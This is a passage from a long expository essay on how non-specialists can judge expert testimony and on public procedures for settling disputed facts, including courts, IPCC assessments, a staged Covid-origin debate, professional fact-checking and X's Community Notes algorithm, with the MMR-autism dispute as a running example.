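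Experts can hide their interests. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that lawyers preparing a lawsuit against MMR's manufacturers had been paying Wakefield, who hadn't disclosed this in his paper. Even a careful parent couldn't have known about the payments in 1998. In 2010 Britain's General Medical Council found that he had acted dishonestly and struck him off the medical register, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper.

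It can also be hard to tell how much a disclosed interest matters. The Danish MMR study received money from Denmark's health ministry and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company that doesn't make the vaccine. Anyone can learn this in a few minutes, but it doesn't show whether the money affected the researchers' judgement.

### Anderson's checklist

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson turned ideas like Goldman's into a practical checklist in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She was worried about democracy because citizens can't hold a government to account for policies based on science unless they can judge which scientific advice to accept, and most of them can't assess the science.

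Her first criterion is expertise, which she arranges as a ladder. Someone with a doctorate in the relevant field ranks above someone with only a first degree, an active researcher ranks higher still, and the field's acknowledged leaders are at the top. The second is honesty. A layperson should check for conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picked data and misrepresentation of opponents. The third is what she calls epistemic responsibility. Responsible scientists submit their work to peer review and respond when others refute them, and they don't promote crackpot theories in other fields. Finally, a layperson should find out whether the people near the top of the ladder agree.

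A layperson who uses several criteria together can catch people who would pass one of them. Duesberg, who denied that HIV causes AIDS, had a high level of expertise, but other specialists disagreed with him. Wakefield also had impressive credentials, but after 2010 he clearly failed the test of honesty.

Anderson thought that anyone with an ordinary education and internet access could apply the checklist. Checking credentials, for example, takes only "a simple Google search". Yet many people still trust the wrong experts. She thought they weren't inclined to apply the criteria, partly because people on opposite sides of politics seldom talk to each other. Her remedies included more discussion across party lines.

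### Does it take an expert to recognise one?

The main objection to all such advice is that it is circular. For example, it would seem to take medical knowledge to judge whether someone has medical knowledge. Goldman notes that Plato's *Charmides* already contains a version of this objection, when Socrates asks how a man could tell a real doctor from a pretender.

In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), Elijah Millgram argues that in modern societies each field's specialists have their own standards for what makes an argument good, which take years to learn. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those standards are sound or whether someone has met them, so a physicist who needs to rely on an economist is in much the same position as a layperson.

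In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a subject in which only experts can recognise experts, because outsiders have no test of their own and can't borrow one from a related subject. Moral and artistic judgement may be examples. Someone with poor moral judgement will tend to pick advisers who share her faults, and learning from them may make her judgement worse, so that she picks worse advisers still. Nguyen doesn't think people on an island are helpless, but he thinks they can easily get trapped in this cycle without noticing.

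Levy applies the objection to ordinary scientific disputes. To judge whether scientists agree too readily, a layperson would need to know how much they should rely on one another, which varies between and within fields. Climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and climate scientists accuse sceptics of taking industry money, so she would also need to know how much each kind of money distorts research. Levy compares a layperson who makes these judgements to an epistemic trespasser. If a distinguished chemist is unreliable about nutrition, someone with no scientific training is unlikely to do better.

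He accepts that people use the criteria, but he thinks they use them only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities and leading journals will trust the people those institutions endorse, just as someone who trusts an anti-vaccine group will trust the group's experts, and she may check their degrees just as carefully. She may know that the medical regulator struck Wakefield off and take this as proof that the authorities persecute dissenters. Using Anderson's checklist more carefully won't help her, because her mistake was to trust the group in the first place.

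This is a powerful objection to Anderson's claim that the checklist is easy to use. But Levy's comparison with trespassing seems too strong. A parent doesn't need to know any immunology to see that Bigtree has no medical training, or that a doctor's undisclosed payments from lawyers are worse than a researcher's salary. And accusations aren't equally good just because both sides make them. Levy could correctly reply that the parent still has to trust whoever reported the payments. To avoid the circularity completely, the parent would need evidence about an expert that she could accept without trusting anyone on either side.

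### Claims that anyone can check later

Goldman's best reply to the circularity objection is that some claims are esoteric only for a while. In 2001 he gave the example of a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Laypeople can't work out whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see. If astronomers keep getting such predictions right, a layperson can infer that they know something he doesn't, without learning any astronomy. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know why her car won't start can see that it starts after the mechanic replaces a part.

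The mechanic is unlikely to succeed this way by guessing, because he could have replaced any of thousands of parts. A good record on yes-or-no questions is easier to get by luck. Someone who is right 90% of the time is about 350 times as likely as a coin-tosser to answer all ten of ten such questions correctly. But if 1,000 people guess, about one of them will get all ten right, and he is the most likely to advertise his record. A layperson therefore needs to know how many other forecasters there were, or to choose one first and then check his later predictions.

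Laypeople can also extend the trust that experts earn this way. If engineers have proved their skill by building bridges that stand up, the people they train and recommend are probably competent too. This is Levy's extension of trust, but it starts from something the layperson has seen for herself. The inference gets weaker with each step, since good engineers can be bad teachers.

Levy replies that track records don't help with the disputes that matter, because if they could settle a dispute, people would already have used them to do so. This explains why nobody argues about eclipses, but many live disputes include some claims that events have already tested, and track records may still help there. Levy also points out that people can misread a success. If new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

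Relying on track records too early can also do harm. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists who each tossed a coin repeatedly to estimate how often it landed heads. They could all see how accurate everyone's past predictions had been. When they adopted some of the opinions of those with the best records, the group became less accurate than when they ignored one another. A few lucky scientists had good records at first, and the others moved towards their mistaken opinions. Everyone's opinions were then so similar that the records could hardly identify the best scientists. Accuracy improved greatly when they waited for fifty tosses before listening to one another. Huang notes that waiting is easy with weather forecasts, where a few more days provide a longer record, but not where each result takes an expensive experiment.

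Public disputes differ greatly in how many chances they offer to check specialists' predictions against what happens. People can check forecasts of storms and elections within days or months, as they can a warning that measles will spread if fewer children get the vaccine. They can also compare climate scientists' published projections with later temperatures, but sceptics dispute the temperature records, so a layperson has to trust whoever compiled them.

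A layperson can test some claims in the vaccine dispute by looking at what happened to autism diagnoses after a suspected cause was removed. Some campaigners blamed thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, for the rise in autism. Manufacturers had removed it from nearly all routine childhood vaccines in the United States by 2001, yet diagnoses kept rising. Japan stopped using MMR in 1993, and in *No Effect of MMR Withdrawal on the Incidence of Autism* (2005), Hideo Honda and colleagues reported that diagnoses in part of Yokohama kept increasing among children born afterwards. These tests are crude, because doctors were also diagnosing autism more readily, which could have hidden a small benefit from the removals. But they count heavily against anyone who said that thimerosal or MMR had caused most of the rise.

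Laypeople can also check whether someone has kept their promises. In April 2025 Kennedy said that his department would know by September what had caused the "autism epidemic". Seitz and Armour reported in 2026 that he still hadn't produced evidence that vaccines were responsible. This doesn't prove that vaccines are safe, but it is a reason to give less weight to his next confident prediction.

The dispute over immigration and support for the welfare state offers very little of this kind. It concerns an average effect in dozens of countries over many years, so no single event will let a voter see whether the researchers were right.

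### What to ask for when there is no track record

Martire, Neal and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts*, distinguish "show-it" performances from "know-it" performances, which are less visible, measurable and immediate. Anyone who listens to a pianist can hear her skill, but when a doctor says what caused a patient's illness, both of them may never find out whether he was right. Martire and colleagues recommend more care with know-it performances and advise evaluators to use several kinds of evidence, including foundational and applied validity.

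A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it gives correct answers. Applied validity means that the expert used it properly in the case at hand. Long experience can't replace either, because an expert might only have been repeating the same mistakes. Some dentists testified for decades that they could match a bite mark on a victim's skin to a suspect's teeth, but in 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president concluded that the technique lacked foundational validity.

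Asking about foundational validity would have helped a parent in 1998, when nobody outside Wakefield's circle knew about the payments. He had described twelve children whom doctors had referred to his clinic, with no comparison group. That method can't show that a vaccine causes autism, whoever uses it. He also acknowledged in the paper that he hadn't proved a link.

The Danish registry studies do much better. A sceptic can reasonably ask whether such studies would detect a harm if there were one. In *MMR Vaccination and Febrile Seizures* (2004), Mogens Vestergaard and colleagues, including Hviid, found in Danish records that children had seizures with fever 2.75 times as often in the two weeks after an MMR injection. So the method can detect harm from this vaccine, and the result should also reassure someone who, like the imaginary Ana, suspects that such researchers would report no harm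 regardless of what they found.

### The "Identify the Expert" experiment

Philosophers have mostly discussed how laypeople could choose experts well. *'Identify the Expert'* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do. The researchers recruited 600 people in England and Wales, representative in age and sex, and divided them equally among three treatments. Each person answered ten two-option economics questions. After each question, they saw the answers of two computerised advisers, which had no names, faces or credentials.

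One adviser, the Expert, always gave the answer that most academic economists had accepted in an earlier survey. The other, the Populist, gave whichever answer had been more popular among 120 members of the public in a pilot study, and was right on four of the ten questions. The researchers explained all this but didn't reveal which adviser was which. Participants then chose one adviser to answer for them. They earned £3.15 if they picked the Expert and £1.05 if they picked the Populist.

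| Treatment | What participants saw before choosing | Chose the Expert | Chose the Expert when the answers they saw matched the Populist's more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own answers and the advisers' | 32.5% | 17.2% |
| 2 | The same, and how many they had got right | 42% | 38.9% |
| 3 | Another person's answers and score, and the advisers' answers | 34% | 33.3% |

In the second and third treatments, participants could usually have identified the Expert with certainty by counting how often each adviser agreed with them. Suppose you learn that you got four of the ten questions right. The Expert is right about everything, so he must agree with you on exactly those four. If the table shows that one adviser agrees with you four times and the other eight times, the first must be the Expert. This works unless both advisers agree with you equally often. Even when there was no such tie,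 only 45.6% of participants in the second treatment and 38.4% in the third chose the Expert, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Most people seem to have picked the adviser who agreed with them. Excluding ties, about 85% did so in the first treatment and 63% in the second. This works well for people who already know the subject, and participants who had answered at least eight questions correctly found the Expert 80% to 100% of the time. It tends to mislead everyone else, because a layperson's mistakes are often widely shared. The experiment illustrates the circularity objection on a small scale, since people needed to know some economics before this method would lead them to the economist.

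In the first treatment, many of the wrong choices were reasonable given what participants believed, but they were badly overconfident in those beliefs. On one question, fewer than a quarter of them were right, but their average confidence was above 80%. Someone that sure of her answers should conclude that an adviser who contradicts them is incompetent. When the researchers put each person's stated confidence into Bayes' rule, the result favoured the Expert for only 57 of the 200.

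That excuse doesn't apply to the other two treatments, where participants knew the score. Wounded pride is also an unlikely explanation in the third treatment, because participants were looking at a stranger's answers. Still, 68% of them chose the adviser who agreed more often with the stranger, and the group did no better than people looking at their own answers. Most participants seem not to have thought of the counting step, much as most people don't see why they should switch doors in the Monty Hall puzzle.

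Alysandratos and colleagues think their results may apply to other technical subjects and to social media, where people often meet opinions without reliable credentials. That is plausible, but the results can't show how well people use credentials, because the experiment included none. Outside the laboratory, people aren't told that one of two advisers is always right, and disagreeing with someone is usually a poor reason to trust them.

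### When people know the expert's politics

In the first study in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026), 208 Americans rated how relevant 18 attributes were to deciding whether someone was an expert on topics such as nutrition, homelessness and abortion. They gave high ratings to personal experience, intelligence and moral character, followed by education and recognition from other experts. They didn't consider the expert's political preferences very relevant.

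The second study tested whether people judged experts in the way they said they did. The researchers wrote short biographies of imaginary experts and varied seven details at random, so an expert might, for example, have a relevant degree but little experience. The 498 participants mostly used sensible criteria. Long study of the topic raised trust by 0.54 standard deviations, a relevant degree by 0.53 and recognition from other experts by 0.41. An Ivy League degree added only 0.11, and a large public following 0.09. Some results were odder. For example, being a self-made multimillionaire raised trust in an investment expert as much as a finance degree did.

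None of these biographies revealed the expert's views. In the third study, 1,776 people who were either pro-choice or pro-life read about the author of a best-selling book on abortion. The author had either a medical degree and long research experience, or a mechanical engineering degree and only three years of research on the subject. Only some participants were told whether the author was pro-choice or pro-life.

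When people didn't know the specialist's political views, they gave the doctor an average of 4.92 on a seven-point scale of trust and the engineer 3.98, so good credentials raised trust by about one point. Agreement raised it by about two points compared with disagreement. An engineer who agreed with them scored 5.05, slightly above the doctor whose views they didn't know, while a doctor who disagreed with them scored only 4.01. By the researchers' measure, political agreement explained more than twice as much of the variation in trust as credentials did (0.195 against 0.075). Pro-choice and pro-life participants were about equally biased.

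In the third study, people still trusted the doctor more than the engineer, whether or not they agreed with the author. But they rated the same academic background as more relevant to abortion when the author shared their opinion. Someone who does this could apply Anderson's checklist sincerely and still favour the expert she agrees with.

The "more than twice" figure comes only from this third study, and the researchers chose abortion because it is a moralised issue that divides people into two camps. Abortion is also partly a moral question, which a medical degree doesn't qualify anyone to answer, so some participants may reasonably have wanted an author who shared their values. Politics might matter much less in a dispute about, say, the safety of a food additive.

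However, shared political opinions can affect trust even on questions that don't involve politics or values. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) let participants learn about other people's politics and how accurately those people sorted geometric shapes into categories. The participants then had to sort shapes themselves, with money at stake, and could ask some of these people for advice. They tended to ask those who shared their politics, even when they had seen others sort more accurately, and wrongly believed that the like-minded were better at the task.

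### Ability and motive

Anderson thinks laypeople can recognise experts but often aren't disposed to try. Levy thinks they are mostly trying already and can't do much better given where they start. In *Believing to belong*, De Cruz (2020) summarises an earlier version of Levy's view as saying that science denialists are unlucky in their sources and no less rational than other people.

The experiments give each view some support. Güngör and colleagues' second study suggests that people can recognise a relevant degree and long experience, as Anderson says. Their third suggests that political agreement often outweighs both. But "Identify the Expert" shows that a good motive isn't enough to identify an expert. Participants had a financial reason to find the Expert, and in the third treatment they had no opinions of their own to defend, yet about two-thirds chose the Populist.

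It is also hard to separate motive from honest error, because someone confident of her opinion has a reason to doubt an expert who rejects it. *Do Populists Listen to Expertise*, which reports experiments with more than 7,500 people in five countries, found that stronger arguments persuaded people with populist attitudes about as much as they persuaded everyone else. But people with populist attitudes were less willing to accept expert advice, almost entirely because they judged it to be politically biased and badly reasoned. They may have wanted to reject the advice and looked for faults, or they may sincerely have expected bias from the people who gave it.

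The two problems need different remedies. Teaching people to ask whether a method is valid, or to notice which claims have already come true, may help them judge experts better, but it won't do much for someone who applies the lesson only to experts she dislikes. She might do better to set her standards before she learns what the experts think, since people weighed credentials sensibly when they didn't know an expert's view. A parent, for example, could decide which qualifications and methods she would trust on vaccines before looking up what experts who meet those standards say.

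## Procedures for settling disputed facts: courts, panels, debates and crowd ratings

If people tend to trust specialists who share their politics, letting each person choose an expert won't produce a common answer. A society can instead use a procedure to settle a disputed question, with rules about what evidence counts, who judges it and what form the answer takes. People who can't agree on an expert may still agree that the rules are fair.

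| Procedure | What goes in | Who judges | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil trial | Testimony from experts hired by each side | A judge, who screens the experts, then usually a jury | A decision that binds the parties |
| Climate assessment | Published research | Hundreds of scientists, with governments approving the summary | Findings with a stated confidence or probability |
| Staged debate | Arguments from two advocates | Judges whom both sides accept | A winner |
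| Professional fact-check | A public claim and the sources on it | A journalist and editors | A rating such as "mostly false" |
| Community Notes | Users' short notes and other users' ratings | An algorithm that looks for agreement between opponents | A note under a post, or nothing |

### Courts

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington in the early 1920s, wanted the jury to hear that he had passed a lie-detector test based on blood pressure. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court rejected this evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among specialists. Many American courts adopted this standard. It defers to specialists, since the judge has to find out what they accept but not whether they are right. However, the judge must first decide which specialists count. People who give lie-detector tests for a living usually believe in them, while many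 psychologists don't. The standard also excludes sound new methods until they are widely accepted.

The US Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, over their children's birth defects. The company's expert cited more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused such defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and laboratory experiments, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished reanalyses of the earlier studies. The justices ruled that a judge must decide for herself whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid before a jury may hear it. They suggested several factors:

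- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- whether it has passed peer review and appeared in print
- how often it gives wrong answers, and whether standards govern its use
- whether specialists generally accept it

An appeals court then applied the new standard and excluded the families' experts again. In 1999 the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to screen testimony to all experts, including engineers.

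Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who partly dissented in *Daubert*, feared that it would turn judges into "amateur scientists". There is some evidence that judges evaluate science poorly. In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges, who overwhelmingly approved of screening experts. But only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea behind the first *Daubert* factor, and only 4% error rates. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) described a study to 144 trial judges and asked whether they would let an expert present it. Serious flaws in the study's design made little difference to their answers.

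The justices expected cross-examination and opposing experts to expose weak evidence that the judge had admitted. But in a 2009 experiment by McAuliff and colleagues, 248 jury-eligible adults noticed when a study lacked a control group but missed two other basic flaws. Martire and colleagues add that experts in adversarial trials struggle to explain their methods to people who know much less, and that court procedure limits how closely anyone can examine them. They think these problems contribute to wrongful convictions.

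An amendment to Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence, took effect in December 2023. The side that calls an expert must now show the judge that, "more likely than not," the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the opinion reliably applies those methods to the case. The drafting committee explained that many judges had wrongly left these questions to juries. The amendment should stop judges from avoiding the task, but it won't improve their understanding of statistics.

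Each side also picks its own experts, which would be a problem even for a perfect judge. If 99% of specialists reject a claim, a jury may still hear one expert for it and one against. Judges can appoint neutral experts, but they seldom do.

A verdict also depends on a standard of proof. In most civil cases a claimant wins if her claim is more likely true than not. Under the rule from the discussion of inductive risk, this threshold of 0.5 makes sense if the two possible errors are equally bad. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, and a ratio of ten to one gives a threshold of about 0.91. So when a drug company wins a lawsuit, the court has found only that the claimants' evidence didn't reach the threshold, not that the drug is safe.

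Americans who believe that a vaccine injured them can claim compensation through a federal programme, in which judicial officers called special masters decide cases without a jury. More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, and the special masters heard a few test cases first. In February 2009 three of them, each deciding a different child's case, rejected the theory that the MMR vaccine and the preservative thimerosal had together caused the condition. In March 2010 they rejected the theory that thimerosal alone had done so. The families had only to meet the civil standard of proof, and experienced officials had heard weeks of testimony from both sides. The rulings decided who received compensation, but nobody was obliged to believe them, and people who distrusted the government's scientists had little reason to trust its special masters.

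### Assessment panels

Courts have to decide the case in front of them, whereas an assessment panel can report that the answer is uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the most elaborate system for reporting uncertainty. For its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications and responded to some 78,000 review comments.

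IPCC authors first grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They grade agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two grades into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence is not a probability. Someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If the authors can also estimate how probable an outcome is, they use a fixed vocabulary:

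| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The authors sometimes add "extremely likely" for 95% or more. Unless they state otherwise, a likelihood implies high or very high confidence.

The scale lets readers follow a conclusion as evidence builds up. In 2001 the IPCC called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 "very likely". In 2013 the panel called it "extremely likely" that humans had caused more than half of the warming, and by 2021 it considered it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet.

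Many readers misunderstand the terms the IPCC uses to express probability. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested these terms on members of the public in 24 countries, who took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. People understood the terms better when the numbers were printed beside them.

A more fundamental charge is that a panel that seeks consensus hides dissent. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues made this argument in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), using sea-level rise as an example. The IPCC had just projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because the IPCC authors thought they knew too little to estimate it. Somebody building a sea wall needs to know about the outcomes that specialists disagree about. The IPCC explained the omission, but anyone who saw only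 the headline range could easily think that 59 centimetres was the worst case.

The IPCC has partly answered this criticism. In 2021 it warned that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" if emissions are very high. CDC officials used almost the same words about vaccines and autism, but the IPCC attached them to a particular scenario, marked them as low confidence and printed them beside a likely range, so readers can tell how much weight to give the possibility.

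Panels can also claim too much. The IPCC's 2007 report included a badly sourced statement that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures and criticised authors for expressing high confidence in statements that had little evidence or were too vague to prove wrong.

Asking specialists separately and publishing the spread of their answers is one way to reveal hidden dissent. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues surveyed 22 ice-sheet specialists this way in 2019, and their 90% range for a high-emissions future included a sea-level rise of more than two metres. The IPCC's terms for agreement and confidence would also suit the dispute over immigration and support for welfare. A panel that read the work of the 73 teams could report low agreement and low confidence, which would be more informative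 than calling the hypothesis true or false.

### A court for science

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed that scientists settle technical disputes through a public hearing. A task force he led for the White House worked out the details in *The Science Court Experiment* (1976). Each side's advocates would list the factual claims they thought important, and their opponents would accept or challenge each one. The challenged claims would go to a hearing, where the advocates would cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would then publish its view of the facts and of the remaining uncertainty, without recommending a policy.

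The idea of a science court attracted prominent supporters, but critics such as the physicist Barry Casper and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin thought these supporters misunderstood the disputes. They argued that people who fight over a power station mostly disagree about risk, fairness and who should decide, and that a ruling on "the facts" would give one side's policy the prestige of science. In Minnesota, for example, Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court to farmers who were resisting a high-voltage power line. The farmers were concerned about the line's effects on health, but they also questioned whether anyone needed it and why it should cross their land. The two sides never agreed on terms, and no court met.

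These criticisms are convincing where the disagreement is mainly about values, but weaker for a narrow question, such as whether vaccinated Danish children received more autism diagnoses than unvaccinated ones. The preliminary exchange of claims might be worth having even without a hearing. Kennedy has accepted that large studies of MMR and thimerosal found no link with autism, so a science court could have recorded that as common ground and concentrated on the vaccines he still disputed.

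### The Rootclaim debate

A privately organised debate about the origin of Covid-19 came close to Kantrowitz's design. Rootclaim, a company that applies Bayes' rule to public controversies, had concluded that the virus probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Its founder, the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, offered to stake $100,000 on a debate. Peter Miller, who had studied the subject in his own time, matched the stake and argued that the virus had spread naturally from animals.

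The two sides agreed on two judges with scientific doctorates, Will Van Treuren and Eric Stansifer. Miller and Wilf debated for about 15 hours over three sessions in the winter of 2023–24 and also submitted written material. Miller relied heavily on the early cases, which clustered around a market that sold live wild animals, even those of patients with no known connection to it. Wilf stressed that the outbreak had begun in a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory, and that the virus had a furin cleavage site, an unusual feature that its closest known relatives lacked. In February 2024 both judges decided for Miller.

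This was a much better test than an ordinary public debate, because the judges had time to check claims and both debaters stood to lose a lot of money if they argued badly. But the verdict didn't persuade Rootclaim, which published a long criticism of the judges' reasoning and still thought a laboratory leak more likely.

The arithmetic helps explain why. Both sides used likelihood ratios but had no large dataset from which to calculate them. For example, they had to estimate how improbable it would be for a virus from a laboratory to cause its first known cluster at that market. Someone who thinks a crowded market is a natural place for any virus to spread will give a very different estimate from someone who compares it with the thousands of other places in Wuhan where people gather. Small differences also multiply. If two people assess ten independent pieces of evidence and differ by a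 factor of three on each, always in the same direction, their final odds differ by a factor of about 59,000. The writer Scott Alexander compared six people's final odds, including those of the debaters and judges, and found that they spanned 23 orders of magnitude.

The debate also couldn't produce missing evidence. China had not released all the early genetic sequences or full records from the Wuhan laboratories, so a sceptic could reasonably think new data might change the answer. The debaters had agreed to pay according to the verdict, but nobody else had agreed to accept it.

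Official bodies have disagreed since then. In January 2025 the US Central Intelligence Agency judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence. That April the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin. In June an expert group advising the WHO reported that most of the available evidence supported natural spread from animals, but that it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory leak without information that China hadn't provided. Some of its members disagreed, and one resigned. The CIA and the WHO's advisers leaned in opposite directions, but both made clear that the evidence was incomplete. The White House page made this much less clear.

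### Professional fact-checkers

Few public claims reach a court or a panel. Fact-checking journalists deal with many more, usually within days. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, interviewed 29 fact-checkers from organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network. Members must pass an independent review of their non-partisanship, fairness, openness about sources and methods, and willingness to correct mistakes. Fact-checkers typically choose claims based on whether they matter to the public, whether they can be verified, how urgent they are and how much harm they could do.

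The American organisation PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A reporter researches the claim and proposes a rating, and a panel of three editors votes on it. Since fact-checkers look for claims that seem doubtful, the claims they rate aren't a random sample of what politicians say. Only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of those by Snopes, another American site, are "true" or "mostly true", according to figures cited in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Anyone who counts a politician's "false" ratings to measure her honesty is partly measuring which of her statements the journalists picked.

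Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler objected in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013) that many political claims are too vague to rate. Fact-checkers may have to decide what a speaker meant, split one sentence into several claims, or judge predictions and causal claims that nobody can yet verify. Suppose a senator says that "studies have linked vaccines to autism". The sentence is literally true, because some published studies have reported a link, but it is false if she meant that good studies support one. To give it a single rating, a fact-checker has to choose an interpretation, and another fact-checker might choose a different one.

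Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker in *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018). The two seldom checked the same statement, but when they did, they agreed fairly well about outright falsehoods and much less about statements in the middle of the scale. Wack and Warren mention a study in which three professionals rated 188 posts from X and agreed only 59.3% of the time. So the objection is much stronger against fine distinctions such as "half true" and "mostly false" than against fact-checking itself. Fact-checkers can avoid much of the problem by stating which interpretation they checked.

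*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes research with over 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Even among people who distrusted fact-checkers, the labels reduced sharing by more than 16%. But professionals can check only a small fraction of what people post, and many conservatives regard them as biased. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced it would end its partnership with fact-checkers in the United States and copy a system from X, formerly Twitter.

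### How Community Notes works

On X, volunteers can write a short note on a post they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". AI systems now write many of the notes (Indicator, *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*), but people still rate them. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach known as bridging. If X simply counted votes, the larger or more active political side would win.

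The algorithm converts the three ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one with this formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is a baseline for all ratings.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, or how readily she calls notes helpful.
- *i*ₙ is the note's quality, or how helpful people find it after allowing for everything else.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

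The Community Notes algorithm assigns users the viewpoint scores that best fit millions of ratings, without any data on who is left-wing or right-wing. People who rate notes alike therefore get similar scores. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared these scores with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries. In each country, the scores reflected the main political divide.

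*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that a note is currently displayed only if its quality term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses a simplified version of the algorithm, in which a note with a quality of −0.08 or less counts as "not helpful" and a note between the two quality thresholds needs more ratings.

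The formula also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for quality as for viewpoints. A simplified example with four raters shows why this matters. Suppose the baseline is 0.3, all the raters are equally lenient, left-wing raters have a known viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1, and we use the penalty only to break ties.

| Who rates the note | Their ratings | Quality | Note's viewpoint | Shown? |
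|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two left, two right | All helpful | 0.70 | 0 | Yes |
| Two left, two right | Left helpful, right not helpful | 0.20 | −0.50 | No |
| Four left | All helpful | 0.12 | −0.58 | No |

In the second row, a quality of 0.2 and a viewpoint of −0.5 predict the ratings exactly: 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the left-wing raters, and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the right-wing ones. In the third row, the note has as many helpful ratings as in the first, but those ratings could reflect either its quality or its viewpoint. Since quality carries the heavier penalty, the algorithm attributes five-sixths of the approval to viewpoint.

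On X, four ratings would never be enough. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works as if every note began with about nine extra ratings of zero, so the note in the first row would need 12 equally enthusiastic ratings to reach 0.40. The penalty helps prevent a few friends from getting one another's notes approved, but it also delays good notes on posts that few raters see. Laprevotte estimates that about a third of the undecided notes that pass the other main checks would also pass the quality threshold if they received more ratings like the ones they already have. A stranger flaw is that another supportive rating can lower a note's quality score if it comes from someone who shares the note's viewpoint.

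### What the notes achieve

A note under a post reduces the post's spread. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) compared posts that received a visible note with similar posts that didn't, before and after the note appeared. Notes cut later reposts by 61.2% on average. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth, though it was smaller for political posts and influential accounts. Notes also nearly doubled the odds that users would delete their posts.

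But most notes arrive late. Half took more than 18.1 hours to appear, whereas a typical post with a note received half of its first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. The notes therefore reduced those posts' total reposts over the 36 hours by only 14.9%. Chuai and colleagues estimate that the reduction would have been 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. By early 2025, the median delay had fallen to about 15 hours, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti.

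These figures don't cover the many misleading posts on which no note ever appeared. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X displayed only 12% of the notes that called a post misleading. Raters rejected about 3%, and the other 85% stayed undecided. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their status and disappeared. Once a note became visible, raters with views unlike its author's gave it more negative ratings, and notes about health or politics were especially likely to disappear.

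X also doesn't display notes confirming that a post is accurate, as Wack and Warren point out, so the system can't help someone who wrongly doubts a true claim. In one experiment they cite, labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. If readers assume that a post without a note has been checked, a system that leaves most notes undecided could mislead them.

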